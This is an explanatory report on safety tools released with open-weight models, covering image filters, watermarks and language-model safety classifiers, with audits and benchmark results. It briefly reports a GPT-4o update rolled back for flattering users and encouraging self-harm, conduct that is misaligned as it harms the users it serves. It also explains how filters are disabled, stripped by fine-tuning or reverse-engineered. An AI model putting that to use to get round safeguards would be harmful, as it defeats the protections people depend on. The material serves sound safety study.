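# Safety tools released with open generative models: filters, watermarks and classifiers, and their limits

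## What is published with an open model and where safety tools sit

A generative model is a computer program that learns to produce text, images or other media by training on a large collection of examples. Training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine the output for a given input. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and offer access through an app or a programming interface (an API). Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers of open-weight models often include safety tools in the same package, such as a filter that blocks explicit pictures, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, or a watermark, a hidden signal that marks an image as machine-made. Anyone who downloads the package can edit these tools or leave them out, so their effect depends on where they sit in the system and who runs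 the model.

### Contents of a release

In November 2025 the company Black Forest Labs released an image model with code and safety tools as well as weights. The model card of *FLUX.2 [dev]*, a document describing the model, its uses and its risks, covers 32 billion weights, reference code for running them, and a licence for non-commercial use. The repository also includes filters for sexual content and for content that infringes intellectual property, and the code contains an example of a watermarking step. The release also links to an industry standard for metadata that developers can use to attach a signed record of an image's origin.

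The European Open Source AI Index, which records what AI developers disclose, found no training code or list of data sources for FLUX.2. Such omissions are usual, so "open-weight" is a more accurate term than "open source" for most of these models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's Llama models as an example. They come with code for running the model but none for training it, and their licence is restrictive. For a complete release, *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) lists the code that prepared the training data, the training code, the evaluation code and data, a technical report and sample outputs, among other components. Missing training data matters for safety because outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of what it removed from the data.

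Licences also vary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) presents two language models released under a usage policy and Apache 2.0, a licence that permits modification and commercial use. The FLUX.2 licence requires users to run filters or review outputs by hand. Black Forest Labs says it may contact known deployers at random to check, but it cannot reach those it doesn't know about.

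Some safety tools are separate models with their own weights. The file list of runwayml's *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, an older image model, has separate folders for the safety checker, the text encoder and the image-generating network. The network generates the same image whether or not the checker then examines it.

### One request, from prompt to output

Suppose someone runs FLUX.2 at home, uploads a photograph of a friend and asks for a beach in the background. The application passes the photograph and the sentence to the code that runs the model. An input filter, if the code includes one, checks both and blocks the request if it looks like an attempt to produce forbidden content. A text encoder converts the sentence into numbers, which the main network uses to turn random noise into a picture over a few dozen small steps. An output filter checks the picture, a watermarking step slightly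 alters its pixels, and the application shows the result. A request to a language model follows much the same path, with a safety classifier (also called a guard model) checking the input, the output, or both.

Safeguards in the training data and the weights are in place before a user sends a request. Black Forest Labs removed several categories of sexual material and known child sexual abuse material from the training data, then trained the model further to suppress certain concepts. These measures affect the images even when no filter is running. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes outside tests in which human labellers noted, for each attempted misuse, whether the model had ignored the prompt, cropped the image or obscured part of it.

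When someone runs a downloaded model at home, the site that supplied the files is not involved in their requests. If they used a company's website instead, the company could run its own filters, keep a log and suspend their account.

So there are four places where a safeguard can act, and release changes who controls them:

| Place | Example of a safeguard | Control before release | Control after release |
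|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removing explicit images | The developer | Nobody can change what the model originally learned from; anyone can train a copy on new data |
| Weights | Training the model to refuse some requests | The developer | Anyone who holds a copy |
| Code around the model | Filters and the watermarking step | The developer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Hosting platform or application | Taking down a model's page; suspending an account | The developer, who chooses where and on what terms to publish | The platform or the operator, on its own servers only |

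In practice, safety tools for open models differ by whether they sit in the weights or in the code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls safeguards inside the model "model-based", because they are hard to separate from it, and calls accompanying filters and watermarks "scaffolding-based". Users can trivially disable the scaffolding, while changing the weights takes some training, though often not much.

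### How well a filter works

A filter can miss harmful items or wrongly flag harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful items it catches, so a filter that stops 90 of 100 harmful prompts has a recall of 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. If it blocks 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts, that rate is 2%.

The share of blocked requests that are actually harmful depends on how common harmful requests are. If 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful, the filter just described stops 90 of them, but it also stops 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198. More than two thirds of the requests it blocks are therefore harmless. A developer can usually lower the false positive rate by making the filter less sensitive, but it will then miss more harmful requests. Users of a hosted service have to accept the developer's choice, while people who run the model on their own machines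 can switch the filter off, and have a reason to if it keeps interrupting harmless work.

### How users change the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a released model on new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a language model on a few thousand of its own medical notes so that the model drafts notes in the hospital's format. This produces a new set of weights, as large as the old one.

An adapter does something similar with a much smaller file. An illustrator could train one on thirty drawings, and anyone who loads the file alongside the original image model would get pictures in the style of those drawings. The best-known kind is the LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights are arranged in large tables called matrices. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of a matrix *W*. A LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the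 model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the adapter needs 65,536 numbers for that matrix, or about 0.4% as many. Files this small are easy to make and share. The Hugging Face page for *FLUX.2 [dev]* has listed 16 adapters and 19 fine-tuned versions.

The same methods can weaken safeguards, and sometimes they do so by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point to research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets eroded a model's safety training. The hospital in the example could end up with a less safe model without anyone there intending it. (How much tampering a safeguard withstands before it fails is its tamper resistance.)

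### Hosted models and downloaded copies

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep changing the system for as long as the service lasts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that it can update filters, watch for patterns of misuse, cut off a customer or shut everything down. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In January 2026, a global backlash over images that undressed women and children led Elon Musk's xAI to restrict how its chatbot, Grok, edits pictures of real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). On a Tuesday in July 2026, Meta launched a feature that could generate images from public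 Instagram accounts, and it had withdrawn the feature by that Friday (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*).

None of this is possible with a downloaded copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone install it, and the old copies would still run.

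Deleting a published model also does little, even when the developer acts quickly, because others may already have copied it. In 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model, WizardLM 2, and took it down a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. A Microsoft image model disappeared from Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, but a user who had archived the files, M-vdBerg, offers an unmodified copy in *Mage-Flow*. Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, which permits such copies.

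Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from the big platforms is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated people can find a copy elsewhere. How long the barrier lasts depends on whether people organise to keep the models available. Users of Civitai, a site for sharing image models, began working together to archive its models after the site indicated that its content policy would have to change, and they increased their efforts when it announced a ban on models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that they had copied the banned models to a rival platform, coordinating the work in a chat channel with hundreds of people.

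A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards, so the most important checks have to come before release. To simulate an attacker, OpenAI fine-tuned its own gpt-oss-120b for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and it reports that the resulting model stayed below the capability level it classes as "High". Developers can also delay publishing the weights. The Chinese company Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, present this as an example for other developers to follow. Staged release gives a developer time to find and fix problems before the weights are public.

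### Three kinds of user

Many people who run an open model keep the defaults and never open the code, although most discussions of removable safeguards focus on determined attackers. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. For these people, a filter works roughly as its developer intended, for example by catching an explicit picture that nobody asked for. However, the defaults depend on which software they install. FLUX.2 runs in the developer's reference code and in two popular programs from other groups, ComfyUI and Diffusers. A filter or watermark that exists only in the reference code would never reach someone who uses another program.

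Developers who build products on a released model can remove the safety tools as easily as anyone, but they have customers and often legal duties, and many of them need some sort of filter. A free one saves them from building their own. Because they run the application, they also have much of the control that the original developer gave up. They can monitor use, update filters and ban accounts within their own service.

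Add-on tools are weak against people who set out to misuse the model. Casper and colleagues describe external safeguards as "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model. These people differ widely in ability. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with off-the-shelf tricks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources close to those of the original developer. The largest models need substantial computing power even to run, which prevents some would-be abusers from using them.

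Tse and colleagues acknowledge that this sorting by skill has a weakness, because one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which an unskilled person then only needs to download. Whether removable tools still reduce harm therefore depends partly on how easy such versions are to find, and hosting platforms have more influence over that than the developer does.

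### Why developers release weights at all

Keeping a model's weights private would avoid an irreversible release with removable safeguards, but it would also forgo considerable benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let people without that money adapt one to a minority language or a narrow job such as legal drafting. A clinic or law firm can run the model on its own computers without sending confidential records to another company. The UK AI Security Institute adds that open weights give users a dependable base that no provider can alter or retire, and that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. Outside researchers can look for flaws that the developer missed, and smaller firms can compete with the few companies that own the largest models. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may outweigh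 the added risk of release for models too weak to be dangerous. The decision is harder for stronger models, and it can no longer be made for those already released.

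## Filters for image models

The filter that researchers have studied most came with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates pictures from written descriptions, which Stability AI released to the public in August 2022. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the software included a safety classifier by default, which would remove "outputs that may not be desired by the model user", and users could readily adjust its parameters. On this description, the filter is meant to spare users pictures they don't want. It could do that well and still fail to stop someone who wants explicit pictures.

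The filter, usually called the safety checker, came with almost no documentation. Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out from the code how it works and then tested what it blocks (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022).

### How the safety checker works

The checker runs after the model has generated a picture and before the user sees it. It checks only the picture, not the prompt, using CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture or a piece of text into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. A picture of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" have similar vectors, so a program can test whether a picture fits a phrase by comparing their vectors.

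The measure it uses is cosine similarity:

cos(*x*, *c*) = (*x* · *c*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in *x* and *c* (the first times the first, the second times the second and so on). The bottom is the length of *x* times the length of *c*. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96.

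The developers chose 17 words and phrases, converted each one into a vector with CLIP and stored the vectors in the filter. They set a similarity threshold for each by hand, between 0.18 and 0.22. The thresholds are this low because even a picture and an accurate caption usually score far below 1 in CLIP. Three more stored vectors represent "special care" concepts, all descriptions of young children. If a picture matches one of these, the filter becomes stricter about the other 17.

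Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, reproduces the code that does this. For each concept *i*, it calculates a score:

*s*ᵢ = cos(*x*, *c*ᵢ) − *t*ᵢ + *a*

Here *x* is the picture's vector, *c*ᵢ is the stored vector for the concept and *t*ᵢ is its threshold. The adjustment *a* is normally 0 and becomes 0.01 after a special-care match, which has the same effect as lowering every threshold by 0.01. The checker blocks the picture if any of the 17 scores is above 0. (The pseudocode in the appendix to Rando and colleagues' paper has the adjustment the wrong way round, although the main text describes it correctly.)

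Suppose the model generates a picture of two adults in swimwear at a pool, and then a similar picture with a child beside them. The thresholds below are the real ones for three of the 17 concepts. The similarities are invented and, for simplicity, the same for both pictures.

| Concept | Threshold | Similarity | Score, adults only (*a* = 0) | Score, with child (*a* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
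| "sexual" | 0.18 | 0.150 | −0.030 | −0.020 |
| "nude" | 0.19 | 0.185 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| "explicit content" | 0.19 | 0.140 | −0.050 | −0.040 |

All three scores for the first picture are negative, so the user sees it if the other 14 are negative too. The second picture's similarity to "young child" is 0.230, above the threshold of 0.22, so the code adds 0.01 to every score. This makes the score for "nude" positive, and the checker blocks a harmless family picture. The developers presumably accepted more mistakes of this kind to miss fewer sexual pictures of children.

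When the checker blocks a picture, the user gets a black rectangle and a message that suggests trying another prompt or random starting point but doesn't name the concept that matched. Boykis got one when trying to generate a picture of dolphins and could only guess why. According to a comment in the code, raising the adjustment makes the filter stronger but also blocks more harmless pictures. A company could therefore make the checker stricter on its own website by changing one number.

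This filter consists of a general-purpose model, 20 stored vectors and 20 thresholds. Nobody trained any part of it to distinguish explicit pictures from others, which made it quick to build and explains most of the faults the audit found.

### What the audit found

The developers had published the 17 concepts only as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Rando and colleagues recovered the words much as an attacker guesses a weak password, by running lists of common and explicit English words through CLIP and looking for vectors identical to the stored ones. The calculation took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone could rent for less than a dollar. It gave exact matches for 15 of the 17 concepts and two of the three special-care concepts, and the researchers had close guesses for the rest.

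After the researchers published, someone pointed them to a plain list of the concepts in a repository belonging to LAION, the organisation behind the model's training images. No page linked to the list, which confirmed their exact matches and corrected their guesses. One concept they had taken for "naked person" was about children.

All 17 concepts were sexual, so the filter didn't cover violence or gore. When the researchers asked the model for violent pictures, the filter let them through, including violent pictures of children. The special-care rule couldn't block these because it only makes the filter stricter about sexual content. Stable Diffusion also placed no limit on realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited at the time in its DALL·E model.

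The checker also missed some of the sexual content it was meant to catch. CLIP produces one vector for the whole picture, so in a detailed scene the explicit part influences the vector less, and the vector matches any one concept less closely. Rando and colleagues suggest dividing a picture into parts and checking each one, or training CLIP further so that explicit content counts for more. Filtering the prompt as well would make evasion harder.

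The odd false positives included some abstract images and pictures of Donald Trump. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of the 15 resulting pictures, none of them explicit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw" ("not safe for work"), an association that nobody chose and that a user couldn't discover from the black rectangle. Fifteen pictures are too few for a precise estimate, and a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 75% would be consistent with the result. The result is also little evidence of how often the checker blocks harmless pictures overall, because the researchers came across this case by chance. But the contrast between the names does show that the checker can wrongly block one subject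 much more often than another.

Outsiders had little time to find any of this before the public release. Stability AI announced a controlled release for researchers on 10 August 2022 and released the model to everyone 12 days later. The developers added the filter only three days before the public release, so the researchers with early access spent most of those 12 days testing a model without it.

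### The hidden list

When Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the developers, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues call this a valid point but think the drawbacks of secrecy outweigh it. Companies that built applications on the model couldn't tell what the filter covered, so they couldn't know they needed a second filter for violence. Outsiders couldn't easily improve the filter. A hidden list could also be used for censorship, because nobody could check what was on it.

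Hugging Face contributor natolambert gave a second explanation in text written for the model card of Stable Diffusion 1.4 (*Add safety module functionality to readme*), saying that the developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. In the discussion of that text, a user asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detected besides nudity, explaining that some people would want to be sure it caught certain things and others would want to know if it was hiding too much. The filter in fact covered only sexual content.

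Neither reason for secrecy is very convincing for an open model. A one-sentence summary, such as "blocks nudity and sexual content but not violence", would not have exposed anyone to explicit material. Secrecy also did little to prevent reverse engineering, since the search took a minute, and people who ran the model themselves could switch the filter off without knowing what was on the list. It mostly affected people who wanted to use the filter properly. Secrecy makes more sense when a company runs the filter on its own servers, because users can't remove it and have to probe it from outside. Even so, Rando and colleagues make the same criticism of OpenAI, which described DALL·E's filter only in general terms.

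They recommend three practices that are ordinary in computer security: documenting each safety measure and its limits, keeping a public list of known failures, and giving outsiders a contact for reporting new ones. Documentation improved slowly. The checker had no model card in September 2022. CompVis, the Munich research group that published the checker, now provides a *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, but its entries for the developer, the licence and the model description all read "More information needed". Stability AI now presents openness as a safety benefit, and says in *Stable Safety* that open models let researchers and authorities "look under the hood". However, researchers and authorities couldn't read the list of blocked concepts in the 2022 release.

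### Measured error rates

The audit showed what kinds of mistakes the checker makes but not how common they are. *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) compares the checker with four other filters, using results from Qu and colleagues (2023) for the older filters. The test material comes from four sets of prompts: 500 from the message board 4chan, 403 from Lexica, a site that collects Stable Diffusion prompts, 30 written from templates, and 500 captions of everyday photographs.

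In the table, precision is the share of blocked items that are unsafe. The false positive rates for the first four filters are not in the paper, but they can be calculated from its figures for accuracy, precision and recall.

| Filter | What it examines | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | Picture | 59% | 52% | about 15% |
| Q16 | Picture | 49% | 73% | about 31% |
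| Q16, fine-tuned | Picture | 77% | 83% | about 10% |
| Multi-headed classifier | Picture | 87% | 78% | about 5% |
| DiffGuard | Prompt | 94% | 95% | 4.5% |

The figures for the safety checker imply that about 300 in every 1,000 test pictures were unsafe. The checker would catch 156 of these, miss 144, and block 108 of the 700 harmless ones. Both error rates are high for someone who only wants to avoid unpleasant surprises.

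The checker's recall is low partly because the unsafe test prompts include horror and gore, which it was never designed to catch. Its recall for sexual pictures alone may well be higher. Its narrow scope doesn't explain the false positives, though. A filter that covers fewer subjects should block fewer harmless pictures, but this one blocked about three times as many as the multi-headed classifier, which covers sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures.

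The multi-headed classifier is a useful comparison because it also starts from CLIP. Qu and colleagues replaced the stored phrases and hand-set thresholds with five small neural networks, one per category, and trained them on only 800 pictures in total. They also assembled the test, so the results probably overstate their classifier's advantage. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the 2022 checker was weak less because of CLIP than because of how the developers used it, and that a small research team could have built a much better filter.

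DiffGuard is a small language model that El Khader and colleagues trained on about 250,000 prompts, 40% of them unsafe. Its scores are the highest in the table, but they aren't directly comparable with the others. Its figures imply that well over half of its test items were unsafe, compared with about 30% for the filters that examine pictures. One likely reason is that an offensive prompt often yields a harmless picture. Precision rises with the share of unsafe items, so DiffGuard would have had higher precision than the others even if it had made mistakes at the same rates.

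It also did worse on harder material. El Khader and colleagues tested ten versions of DiffGuard on 600 prompts, 200 of them unsafe and based on prompts from a published attack on image filters. The version in the table flagged none of the harmless prompts but missed 20% of the unsafe ones. Another version missed only 2% but flagged 52% of the harmless ones. The largest version kept both kinds of error just under 4%.

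A prompt filter can save computing time by stopping a request before the model generates a picture. El Khader and colleagues expect the method to extend to video generators, where checking the output would mean checking many frames. However, a prompt filter can't catch an explicit picture that the model produces from an innocent prompt, or check a photograph that the user uploads. The second gap matters more now that newer models can edit photographs.

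### Filters released with later models

Later developers have followed different practices. Stability AI released its next widely used model, Stable Diffusion XL, in 2023. The *SD-XL 1.0-base Model Card* explains how to install an invisible watermark along with the rest of the software, but it does not mention a safety checker. The old checker could still run with the new model. El Khader and colleagues show violent and sexual pictures that Stable Diffusion XL generated with the checker switched on.

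Black Forest Labs' filters for FLUX.2 check what the user submits as well as what the model produces. The input check matters because FLUX.2 edits photographs. In tests that Black Forest Labs commissioned from the firm Cinder, human labellers judged whether a picture might be non-consensual intimate imagery by considering whether the person was undressed and whether the labellers could identify the person from the prompt, the uploaded photographs or general knowledge. A filter that checks only the finished picture, like the one from 2022, lacks most of that information.

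In January 2026 Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 [klein], a smaller and faster series with the same kinds of filter in the repository. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, the models with 9 billion weights have the same filtering requirement as FLUX.2 [dev], but for those with 4 billion weights the company only encourages filters or manual review.

| Model | Filter included | Does the developer require it? |
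|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022) | Sexual content, output only; on by default | No, but the model card gives use with the checker as the intended use |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | None named on the model card | No requirement on the model card |
| FLUX.2 [dev] (2025) | Sexual content and intellectual property, input and output | Yes, or manual review |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B (2026) | Sexual and protected content, input and output | Yes, or manual review |
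| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B (2026) | Sexual and protected content, input and output | No, only encouraged |

The models in the last row are the easiest to run at home. They need about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer has, and people may use them commercially. The Hugging Face page for the 4B base model, whose filters are optional, has shown about 229,000 downloads in a month, slightly more than the 223,000 shown for FLUX.2 [dev], whose filters are compulsory.

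Black Forest Labs' model cards do not make clear whether the FLUX.2 filters run automatically. The sample code on the card for FLUX.2 [dev] loads the model, generates a picture and saves it, with no explicit filtering step. The 2022 release, despite its faults, had the advantage that its filter ran unless somebody turned it off, so even people who had never thought about filters used it. When users have to find and connect a filter themselves, mostly companies and careful hobbyists will do so.

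A default filter also works only if it is in the program people use, and the number of such programs is growing. When Black Forest Labs released a new open-weight model in October 2026, the software available for it included the company's own reference code and five programs from other groups. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) also links to tools for training LoRAs on the day of release, and one version of the model runs on graphics cards with only 8 gigabytes of memory.

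Companies that host a model can choose a different filter. NVIDIA hosts the 4B version of FLUX.2 [klein], and the terms in its *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b* also cover Cosmos Guardrail, NVIDIA's own safety tool. NVIDIA therefore appears to use this tool to filter another company's model.

Black Forest Labs also uses more protection on its own servers than it releases for download. Its hosted services filter hate, violence, gore and depictions of self-harm as well as sexual content. They combine in-house filters with ones from Microsoft and the moderation company Hive, and business customers can adjust some of them, such as the gore filter. The downloadable filters cover fewer kinds of content. The company does not list violence, the main gap that Rando and colleagues found in 2022, among the categories for the filters in its FLUX.2 repositories.

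Some evidence suggests that filters add to the safeguards in the FLUX.2 weights. Cinder tried about 3,800 prompts on FLUX.2 and competing models to test whether they would produce sexual images of children or non-consensual intimate images. Black Forest Labs reports that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. It says further tests suggested that standard moderation during use could nearly eliminate the remaining vulnerabilities. The company paid for these tests, and it does not report recall or a false positive rate for the moderation. A small business choosing a filter for its website would need both figures, and would need to know whether the result applies to the free filters or only to the commercial ones.

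## Safety classifiers for language models

A company that runs a chatbot has more free safety classifiers to choose from than one that hosts an image model, and far more test results to compare. Most of these classifiers are language models that a developer has trained further to judge text. Like the image filters, they are easy to leave out.

### How a language model becomes a classifier

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A developer can turn the model into a classifier by training it to answer a question with one of two words, then comparing the probabilities of those words.

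Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe how Meta built a safety classifier from a language model with 7 billion weights. The input has four parts: a numbered list of harms with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the conversation, and the format for the answer. The answer must begin with "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line gives the numbers of the harms involved. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Only the reply is unsafe, because it falls under criminal planning.

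Meta needed little data to train its safety classifier. Its in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and the researchers trained on three quarters of them. In some training examples, they deleted the relevant harm from the list of harms in the input and changed the correct answer to "safe". This taught the model to apply the list it was given, so a developer could later shorten the list without retraining.

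The probability of the first token serves as a score. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives a formula for its own classifier, which answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text breaks a particular rule:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + *α*) / (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + exp(LL(No)/*T*) + 2*α*)

LL is the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of a token's probability, so exp(LL(Yes)) is the probability of "Yes". In its tests, Google set *T* to 1 and *α* to 0, which reduces the formula to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. Raising *T* or *α* moves the score towards 0.5, so with *T* at 2 it would be about 0.59. Google repeats the question for each kind of harm and uses the highest score as the overall score.

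The developer then chooses a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 blocks a text that scores 0.67, while a threshold of 0.8 allows it. A children's app might use 0.5 and a crime writers' forum 0.8, with the same classifier.

Classifiers usually check a reply only after the chatbot has finished it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a second version of its classifier that scores each token as the chatbot produces it. This lets an application stop a harmful reply partway through.

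### Fixed lists and written policies

Most of these classifiers come with a fixed list of harms, and the lists differ. ShieldGemma's list covers sexual content, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence and obscenity. Qwen3Guard's also includes copyright violations, personal information and politically sensitive topics. In the table, B stands for billion weights.

| Classifier | Developer | Early release | Latest version |
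|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | 7B, December 2023 | Llama Guard 4: 12B, April 2025 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2B, 9B and 27B, July 2024 | ShieldGemma 2, for images: April 2025 |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | 8B, October 2024 | Granite Guardian 4.1: 8B, April 2026 |
| NemoGuard | NVIDIA | 8B, 2025 | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety: 4B, June 2026 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6B, 4B and 8B, 2025 | The same |
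| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20B and 120B, October 2025 | The same |

A November 2026 comparison in *Exstill* still used Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which suggests their developers had not replaced them by then.

The last classifier in the table, gpt-oss-safeguard, judges text against a policy that the developer writes and supplies with the text. Before giving a verdict, the model writes out its reasoning about the policy, which the developer can read. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating, which no standard list of harms would cover. The developer can change the policy by editing its text, whereas a conventional classifier learns only from labelled examples and would need new ones and more training. OpenAI first built a tool of this kind for its own use, training it by rewarding verdicts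 that matched those of human experts. It prepared the public release with ROOST, a group that develops open-source safety tools.

This flexibility makes the policy's wording important. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends including definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples, and warns against vague words such as "usually". Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. Adding more policies to the same request lowers accuracy somewhat. To make gpt-oss-safeguard stricter, a developer mainly rewrites the policy, rather than lowering a threshold as with ShieldGemma.

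The two approaches have since moved closer together. Even the first Llama Guard could apply new categories that a developer described in its input. IBM lets developers add their own criteria to Granite Guardian's built-in ones. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) combines a fixed list with support for custom policies and optional reasoning. In NVIDIA's tests on policies for different industries, reasoning raised the model's score from 0.72 to 0.83 for game development but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 for film production.

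### A benchmark of 14 classifiers

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), the largest recent comparison of these tools, tests 14 open classifiers on 79,331 texts from four existing datasets. HarmBench contributes 103 requests for harmful content, and StrongREJECT contributes 154. BeaverTails contributes 11,553 texts that human annotators had judged harmful. The other 67,521 texts (85%) come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments from the web, and include every safe text in the benchmark.

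The 4B version of Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, at 83.97%. Several larger models did much worse. Llama Guard 4 missed 67% of the unsafe texts, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed 75%. Across all 14 classifiers, the correlation between size and recall was 0.21, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

Harsh and colleagues rank the classifiers by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. Recall does not count false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every message would have perfect recall but be useless. The false positive rates in this table are not in the paper, but they follow from its figures for recall and precision.

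| Classifier | Size | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 4B | 84% | 69% | about 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8B | 77% | 75% | about 31% |
| Granite Guardian | 8B | 69% | 77% | about 25% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 4B | 47% | 89% | about 7% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 45% | 82% | about 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 33% | 79% | about 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 25% | 81% | about 7% |

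Qwen3Guard appears twice because it has three labels: safe, unsafe and controversial. The benchmark's main ranking counts "controversial" as unsafe (the strict setting). Qwen3Guard ranked first under that setting, but it flagged nearly half of the safe texts. It would have ranked tenth if "controversial" had counted as safe.

The loose setting also allows a fairer comparison between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, because both wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe texts. Qwen3Guard caught 47% of the unsafe texts and gpt-oss-safeguard only 25%, so a more cautious threshold can't explain the whole difference.

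The labels explain more of it. For the web fragments, Harsh and colleagues used scores from Perspective, an older toxicity classifier from Google, and counted a text as unsafe if its score was above 0.5. On most of the benchmark, then, a high score means agreeing with Perspective. That favours models that object to swearing and insults. Gpt-oss-safeguard caught 61% of the texts about suicide and self-harm but only 9% of those labelled as profanity. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent texts and 12% of the profane ones. (The original Llama Guard's six categories don't include profanity at all.)

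Both models did much better on requests for harmful content. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the HarmBench requests and 93% of the StrongREJECT ones, while gpt-oss-safeguard caught 81% and 83%. Qwen3Guard caught all of the HarmBench requests but only 55% of those from StrongREJECT, on which five other classifiers had perfect recall. The two sets are small, but they are closer to what a chatbot operator worries about than rude sentences from the web are. Perspective's labels can't explain gpt-oss-safeguard's poor result on BeaverTails, where it caught 36% of the texts that people had labelled as harmful.

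### OpenAI's own results

OpenAI reports far better results for the same model. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. In the 14-model benchmark, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had a precision of 81% but a recall of 25%, which gave it an F1 score of 38%. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), it scores 82.9% on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022 and 79.9% on ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a public chatbot. The 120B version scores 82.9% and 79.3%, so the extra size made almost no difference on these datasets.

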